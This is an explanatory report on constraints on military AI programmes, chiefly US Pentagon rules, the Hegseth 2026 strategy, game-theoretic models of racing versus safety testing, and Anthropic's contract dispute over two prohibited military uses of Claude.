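# What restrains military AI in different states, and whether safety commitments survive strategic competition

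## What can restrain a military AI programme, and what competition is expected to do to the restraint

Military AI is artificial intelligence software that armed forces use to fight or prepare to fight. Most of it helps officers make decisions by sorting images, drafting plans and ranking options, and is not itself a weapon. Much of it comes from companies that sell similar models to the public. States build it under very different constraints. In the United States, a supplier can turn down a contract, a judge can suspend a government decision and Congress can withhold money. In China, the ruling party sets the goals and the limits, and few people outside it can object.

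A constraint is anything that can stop, delay or limit a military AI programme against the wishes of those running it. It is hard to say whether constraints will last, because a government that holds back gives something up immediately and cannot be sure its rivals are holding back too.

### What military AI covers

The best-documented system for target selection is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and the US military uses to find and strike targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in live drone or satellite video. On one screen, the user picks a target, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets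 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Pentagon reportedly uses AI in that war to rank targets and to judge whether striking them is legal.

Intelligence analysts have more material than they can review. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images Maxar collects in a single day. Maven's models first label and count vehicles or people, and analysts then check the labels.

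The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, an AI system for military planning, in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI won the prototype contract and that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would get the system first. Thunderforge uses several software agents to look for weaknesses that human planners have missed in a war plan. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that the Indo-Pacific command tried parts of the system in a tabletop exercise.

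Drones are the most visible military use of AI. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that can identify and destroy a target without explicit human permission (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). These drones are autonomous weapons, which means that once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action.

EU-GUARDIAN, a project supported by the European Defence Fund, is building an automated system to handle cyberattacks on military networks. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expects cyber warfare to adopt AI fastest because it already runs at machine speed and has no logistics to slow it down.

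Rules cover some of these uses more easily than others. A ban on autonomous weapons covers the drone, but it does not cover Maven as long as a person gives the order, however many targets the software has shown that person.

### Who can say no

Companies can refuse to sell, or sell on terms that forbid certain uses. A refusal works only while no other supplier can do the job. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the programme that led to Maven Smart System, and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over the work shortly afterwards, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. The simplest way round a company's refusal is substitution, which means replacing the company with a supplier that accepts the use. Substitution can take time. After Anthropic refused two military uses of its model Claude in 2026, the Pentagon official Emil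 Michael conceded that his department had depended on a single AI vendor for its classified networks and could not easily switch on other models. He also promised that this would never happen again.

A government can also use its contracts to prevent an AI company from refusing lawful military uses. The US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, published an AI strategy in January 2026 in which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). This language lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the company's own policy.

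Testers, certifiers, security officers and lawyers inside a defence ministry can also withhold approval, keeping a system off a network or out of the field until it passes. They know more than any outsider, but they answer to the people whose programmes they are holding up. Hegseth lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute.

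Statutes bind a ministry more firmly than its own rules do, because a minister may waive those rules but only parliament can repeal a law. Parliaments also control the budget, and courts can suspend or void a decision that breaks the law. Governments get around these checks by exempting defence from general AI legislation, by pleading national security or emergency, and by classifying the facts that a judge or a committee would need. Delay also helps governments, because a ruling restrains very little once the system has been used in war.

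Public debate can restrain a military AI programme only indirectly, when employees, journalists, campaigners or voters put pressure on a company or a politician to stop, as Google's staff did in 2018. Secrecy can weaken that pressure. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observe that AI has two layers of secrecy, because companies hide how their models work and armed forces hide what they do with them.

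Under state direction, the government sets both the goals and the limits for military AI, and no supplier, judge or voter can overrule it. The usual example is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian companies and universities into defence development. Limits can still exist, because leaders who fear losing control of their own forces have good reason to keep a person in the chain of command, and engineers anywhere can report that a system does not work. But whoever set a limit can drop it at any time. The distinction between state direction and the American arrangement is blurred, because a government that shuts a supplier out of defence work for refusing to allow a particular use of its technology has moved some way towards directing its industry, even if the supplier can still sue.

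### Limits on use, reliability rules, and how to tell whether either has held

Official documents often use the word "responsible" for two different kinds of commitment about military AI. A limit on use, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, is a promise to forgo a military use even if it would work. A reliability rule is a promise to test a system or keep it under command, and it serves the military that makes it, because militaries don't want weapons that fail or attack the wrong side. Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute point out that defence engineers have always used "safety" to mean something like reliability. They cite a standard scale for safety functions on which the strictest grade allows at most one failure per 10,000 times the function is needed, and the loosest allows up to one in ten.

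Some promises that appear to limit military AI only require it to be reliable. If a company refuses to let its model fire weapons because the model still makes too many mistakes, that reason will no longer apply once the model improves enough.

To judge whether a commitment has survived, one has to ask several things of it.

- Is the text still in force? Governments and companies can rewrite a promise before anyone has to break it.
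- Who can enforce it? If only its author can, it is a statement of intent.
- Did anyone keep it when that was costly? Forgoing a weapon that one cannot build yet proves little.
- Did substitution undo it?
- If it lapsed, did anyone restore it? A wartime exception may end with the war or turn into ordinary practice.

A single answer to whether a restraint worked can mislead. Google gave up its work on Maven because its employees objected, but the programme continued without the company and grew.

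### The security dilemma as a game between two states

The usual reason to expect such promises to fail is the security dilemma, which Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, defines using the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Scharre notes, with reference to Charles Glaser, that this is not bad in itself, because it may deter a rival. It becomes harmful when the rival responds and both end up worse off. Scharre's main example is speed. If one side lets machines make decisions because they are faster, the other side may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines make bad decisions.

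Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a state judges a rival's civilian technology partly by how far the rival's firms must obey their government, because greater obedience makes it harder to trust that a civilian AI model will stay civilian. Kot uses this to explain why the United States moved from controls on exports to particular Chinese users towards restrictions on the whole country. This implies that a company's freedom to refuse its own military may reassure a foreign one, and that a government weakens that reassurance if it removes the freedom. Kot's evidence is a single case, and he warns against treating market economies and state capitalism as neat opposites.

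In a simple game that models the dilemma, two states, A and B, each have a new military AI system. Each state either tests its system fully before fielding it or skips the testing to field it sooner. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − c |
| **A skips** | 4 − c, 0 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

A state's payoff is 4 if it is alone in the field and 0 if it is left behind. The variable c is the harm a state suffers when its own untested systems fail, for example when aircraft crash, weapons strike its own troops, or the enemy easily fools a system.

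If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 − c by skipping, so A does better by skipping when c is below 1. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 2 − c by skipping, so A does better by skipping when c is below 2. There are therefore three ranges to consider: c below 1, c between 1 and 2, and c above 2.

If c is below 1, skipping is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore skip and each gets 2 − c, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used that phrase for military AI rules in February 2026.

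If c lies between 1 and 2, either outcome can hold, because each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is testing or skipping. If A thinks that B will test with probability p, testing brings A 3p on average and skipping brings 2p + 2 − c, so A should test when p is greater than 2 − c. A must therefore be more than 80 per cent sure that B will test when c = 1.2, but only more than 20 per cent sure when c = 1.8. Secrecy does harm in this range because it makes such confidence harder to reach. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports a Chinese analyst's view that secrecy is an obstacle for both countries, because the systems are too sensitive for anyone to verify a rule about them.

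If c is above 2, testing dominates. Each state tests out of self-interest, and no treaty is necessary.

If the restraint is a limit on use rather than a testing requirement, each state chooses between forgoing an autonomous weapon and fielding one that works. Then c is close to zero, because it counted only the loss from failure, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Reliability rules can therefore be expected to last longer than limits on use. Constraint can also raise c, because a court, supplier or electorate that can punish a government for breaking its promise adds a penalty. A penalty above 2 has the same effect as a weapon that often fails, but substitution removes the penalty.

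There are good reasons to treat the prediction as tentative. A state acts on the value of c it believes in, and with new technology nobody knows the true value. Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so a military can skip tests even without pressure from a rival. The people who set the schedule were presumably not on board, and people give less weight to harm that falls on others. Armed forces also tolerate accidents in a way that civilian industries do not. Accidents accounted for almost a third of US military deaths between 2006 and 2020.

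War changes the payoffs too. If fielding a system alone becomes worth 6 instead of 4, skipping tests is the better choice against a rival that tests, for any c up to 3. The value of c also leaves out harm to everyone else, including civilians whom an untested system kills, unless somebody holds the government accountable for it.

Hegseth writes in his strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which amounts to a claim that c is in the range where the United States gains by skipping precautions. He still treats the two kinds of commitment differently, requiring company limits on lawful use to be removed from every contract but keeping the testing rules and letting a board waive them case by case. This is roughly the order in which the commitments fail in the game, though the standing waiver board already weakens the testing rules.

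### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known formal treatment of the same worry is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The paper is not about armies, but Armstrong and his co-authors meant the model to fit other technology races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.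 When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by lowering its safety.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s times e. But disaster also becomes more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

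Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak teams take the risks. If all teams know every team's skill, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
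|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one that took risks. For example, with enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 4, the risk is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two.

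Oddly, ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row of the table, and Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of them a hazard. Between bitter rivals, open knowledge of everyone's skill is at least as dangerous as each team knowing only its own. When the enmity is milder and skill counts for little, open knowledge can be the safer of the two.

This is consistent with the two-state game, where a state in the middle range needs to know more about its rival, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In the game it helps to know that the rival tests, while knowing how good its systems are mostly hurts in the race. Both models are compatible with Scharre's recommendation that states be open about their testing procedures, provided they don't reveal how strong their systems are.

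Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple, and it leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. This omission matters for military AI because states at war may come close to that preference.

### Whether there is a race at all

All of this assumes something like a race, and several writers deny that there is one. Scharre applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivals' military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a historical 4 to 5 per cent. One estimate put US military research on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget, and Scharre still spoke of roughly 1 per cent in the later interview with Rodriguez. He sees a contest over who adopts the technology well. CEPA, another Washington think tank, adds that nobody agrees on how to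 measure who is ahead, so carefully chosen statistics can support any story.

These points are better evidence against the label than against the danger. A budget share is weak evidence of how hastily an army fields what it buys, and Scharre warns in the same article of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which fear of falling behind leads militaries to cut testing.

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that competition in military AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. A state could win permanently only by conquering its rival or crippling it for good. Otherwise, its lead erodes through publications, copying, espionage and poached staff. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted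 for decades. They also accept that an AI able to improve itself might let a leader pull away, though they expect diminishing returns there too.

If they are right, the model of Armstrong and colleagues fits military AI badly, because its outcome depends entirely on who comes first. The two-state game still applies in a milder form, since a short-lived lead is worth less. If the payoff for fielding a system alone is 3.5 instead of 4, skipping dominates only when c is below 0.5. Their argument is strongest for long peacetime competition between large powers and weaker for a country under attack, where four months without an answer to the enemy's drones can mean losing territory and lives.

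The other objection is that talk of a race is itself harmful. Arbel and Tokson think it can create the rivalry it claims to describe, because each side sees the other's hurry as a threat and hurries in turn. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations gain from this talk, invoking a race with China to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI than defence engineers would otherwise accept, and then replacing the established tests with looser ones of their own. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the field of technological risk analysis. During a real nuclear arms race, Starr proposed a numerical ceiling for the risk from nuclear power, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk, and society should decide how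 much of it to accept.

Starr's example shows that rivalry does not by itself force a country to lower its standards. It is less clear how much effect talk of a race has had so far. Khlaaf and West document new definitions and testing methods and infer danger from them, but they do not count accidents that the older methods would have prevented. Their stronger point is about the authority to decide how large c is and how much of it a country should accept. A government can put these questions to its engineers and its parliament, but if it declares that speed wins, it settles them without consulting either.

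## The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons and AI testing

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a revised version in January 2023. Because the directive is not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive parts of it without asking Congress.

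The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets up an approval procedure, so it is a rule about reliability and not a limit on use. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 revision did not add it. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of that revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

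### Which weapons need approval, and from whom

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular column of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile fired at a column the operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous.

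An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls under an exemption.

| Type of weapon | Illustration | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes in on a tank column an officer has picked | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack by objects | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
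| Autonomous but supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | A similar gun on an uncrewed boat | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that finds and disables drones | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that hunts for a model of tank | Yes, twice |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers in both rounds of review. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A weapon must go through review again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

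Before development, the reviewers must verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends or, if it cannot, will break off or request new instructions from an operator. They must also check that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, that there is a realistic test plan, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must confirm that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that operators have adequate training and a clear way to switch it off. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and the legal review must be complete.

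Neither list addresses whether the United States should forgo a weapon that works. In the glossary, reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's best-known sentence requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained this requirement, and neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the term.

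An officer can exercise the judgment at launch instead of at the moment of attack, by choosing where the weapon will search, for how long and for what. The reviewers decide what qualifies. Releasing the tank-hunting drone for half an hour over a valley that the officer knows to be empty of civilians might well qualify, but releasing it for a week over a town probably would not.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase open, because the right amount of supervision depends on the weapon and the place. A rule that a person must approve every shot, for example, would forbid a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. But an open standard is very hard to enforce from outside, because it is too vague for anyone to show that the reviewers have broken it.

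In "cases of urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the senior review may ask the deputy secretary to waive it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises this provision and the lack of transparency around it. The waiver covers only the senior review and leaves in place the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

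The Pentagon does not disclose how the reviews turn out. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon, though a rejection would be the best evidence that the procedure restrains anyone.

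### From the 2020 principles to "hard-nosed realism"

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles, which say that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, people remain answerable for what the AI does, and developers try to reduce unintended bias, document their methods, test each system for defined uses and make sure operators can switch it off. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 added the principles, a change the Arms Control Association counted among the significant differences from the 2012 version.

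Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 gives "Responsible AI" a different meaning. It was one of three memoranda his department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the section on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He gives officials 90 days to write benchmarks for a model's "objectivity". The same paragraph contains the "any lawful use" clause, which Anthropic resisted and other suppliers accepted. The clause's 180-day deadline passed on 8 July 2026.

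The section contains nothing about testing, human judgment or the five principles. Hegseth does not repeal the principles, but he orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. The equity principle looks most at risk, since he writes in the same section that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department.

Other deadlines in the Department of War memorandum leave less time for checking. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a main criterion for buying them. A new model may behave differently from the previous version, and 30 days is little time to test it, so some testing will probably have to follow deployment. Seven lead projects, including one on drone swarms and one on AI agents for planning and strikes, had six months to show first results. An official who refuses a request for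 data from the department's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal.

Hegseth's stated reason for the hurry is that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The memorandum does not mention China, although competition with China is the usual explanation for the hurry. It refers to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" without describing what any rival has built. This makes the argument hard to test and leaves open what a rival would have to do before the Pentagon could slow down.

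The strategy also concentrates authority in Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the Barrier Removal Board and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth does not exempt Directive 3000.09 from the board's waivers, although it is unclear whether the board has ever granted a waiver for an autonomous weapon.

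### Whether the directive has changed

The 2023 text remained in force through 2025 and into summer 2026. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), published in late July, discusses how the update should define an autonomous weapon. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public since.

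NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But it also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

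The order also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance listed prohibited uses, including removing people from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, either of which might restore some of the prohibitions. But the public list, which lasted less than two years, was one of the few real limits the US government had placed on its own use of military AI.

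Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the haste. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) adds that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, to get an ally to restrict US access to its bases or airspace. This argument appeals to the military's own interest, so it ought to carry weight even with officials who care only about winning. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he had received no reply.

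Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. That trust is reasonable as long as testers have the time and staff to check whether the weapons are reliable.

### The offices that apply the rules

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The office oversees the testing standards for autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and evaluates the results. It also sets the rules for collecting data once a weapon is in use.

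In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He justified the cut in a memorandum by saying the office did redundant work that no law required. The office's duties under Directive 3000.09 stayed the same, so about half as many people now have to cover them while the department tries to field AI faster. Congress created the office by statute, which protects its existence. The statute also requires enough staff for the director's duties but doesn't specify a number.

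The rules on civilian harm have had a similar history. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 sets out how the military should reduce and investigate harm to civilians. It was still formally in effect in June 2026, when the Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026) listed it among its references. But US newspapers had reported in March 2025 that officials planned to close two bodies that help apply it, the Pentagon's civilian-harm office and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises commanders. Congress had established the centre in law, so Hegseth could cut it back but needed Congress to abolish it.

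### What Congress has enacted and what it has only proposed

Most of the provisions Congress has enacted on autonomous weapons require the Pentagon to report to it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither provision bans any weapon or gives Congress a vote on whether to approve one.

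The act for fiscal 2026 created a steering committee inside the Pentagon to plan for more advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the committee could lose momentum unless members of Congress keep asking about it. It finds it encouraging that Senator Jim Banks sent a letter requesting a briefing within 60 days. Banks suggested the briefing cover competition with China, so Congress can use oversight to push for speed as well as caution.

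The stronger provisions are in the bill for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States. It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. But the committee largely endorses these weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

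If the testing rules became law, the Barrier Removal Board would have no authority over them. The bill would do less to strengthen the requirement for human judgment, because it would prohibit planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves that phrase as vague as it is in the directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, says that AI in mission planning needs legislative oversight "at a minimum", but that controls should not constrain it unnecessarily.

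Another part of the bill could weaken independent testing by letting the organisation that wants a weapon also judge whether it works. Section 917 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As of early October 2026, Congress had not settled the final act, and only the Senate's version contained this section.

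### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

Most of the AI that US forces reportedly used against Iran in 2026 was software that helps people choose targets. The directive barely covers such software because it excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this exclusion is out of date, and that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a system such as Maven would have to meet at least the testing and legal-review rules for semi-autonomous weapons.

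Press accounts are the main source for how the military used AI in the campaign. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate the first day's 1,000 attacks, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many officers work in parallel, so this average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a target. A Bloomberg article, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also reports that the military used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations.

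The worst known error was a strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither NOTUS nor NDTV reports that AI chose the school, and a human analyst using an old record could just as easily make the same mistake. Speed might still have mattered, because a faster process leaves less time to notice that a record is old. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

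A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Another official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 states that a human operator has always been in the loop. This misdescribes the directive, which defines and permits weapons that, once activated, need no further input from an operator. The officials may be right about current practice, but the directive does not guarantee that a human will be in the loop.

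Pentagon planners expect the practice to change. In April 2026, the department approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it publicly. The edition, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also contains new material on reducing civilian harm and warns commanders not to rely too much on AI without oversight. The doctrine explicitly bases its case for removing people on what rivals might do, as the security dilemma would predict.

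### Rules on paper and rules in practice

The text of the reliability rules has mostly survived. Directive 3000.09, the 2020 principles within it and the civilian-harm instruction all outlasted the change of administration. The Pentagon has also added an instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requiring a person to review and approve any AI-written change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

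In practice these rules have become weaker, because fewer people apply them and have less time to do it. For example, many anti-drone weapons fall under the directive's exemption for supervised defence, so they get only ordinary safety and legal reviews. On 28 September Hegseth ordered officials to complete those legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. The services also may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Some of this is sensible, since delay also harms a base under drone attack and a second identical test adds little. But officials must now sign an explanation if they reject a commander's request, and approvals carry no such requirement.

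Two days later Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Trials against real opponents could expose faults that a test range would miss. But the directive counts use in combat as fielding, unlike exercises and experiments, so an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions must pass the senior review or receive a waiver before the military can see how it performs in combat.

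The project is moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that its leaders had already issued new deadlines. If they field weapons at that pace, senior reviewers will have to either slow them down or approve weapons much faster, and the Pentagon's secrecy about reviews will make it hard to tell which happened.

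## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

The Pentagon can waive its own rules on autonomous weapons, but to avoid a condition in a supplier's contract, it has to persuade the supplier to drop it or buy from someone else. Between autumn 2025 and March 2026, it tried to get Anthropic to drop two such conditions on the use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a danger to national security.

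The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The order, issued on 27 August, sets out the facts that neither side disputed and rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion of the company. The two sides disagree far more about the law than about what happened.

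### From Top Secret clearance to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. D.C. Circuit judges described this as use "in connection with various military operations", in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

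The military accepted a usage policy along with the model. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated these prohibitions as a security risk before the dispute.

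The dispute began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the appeals case dates this demand to September 2025. Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers in his January strategy.

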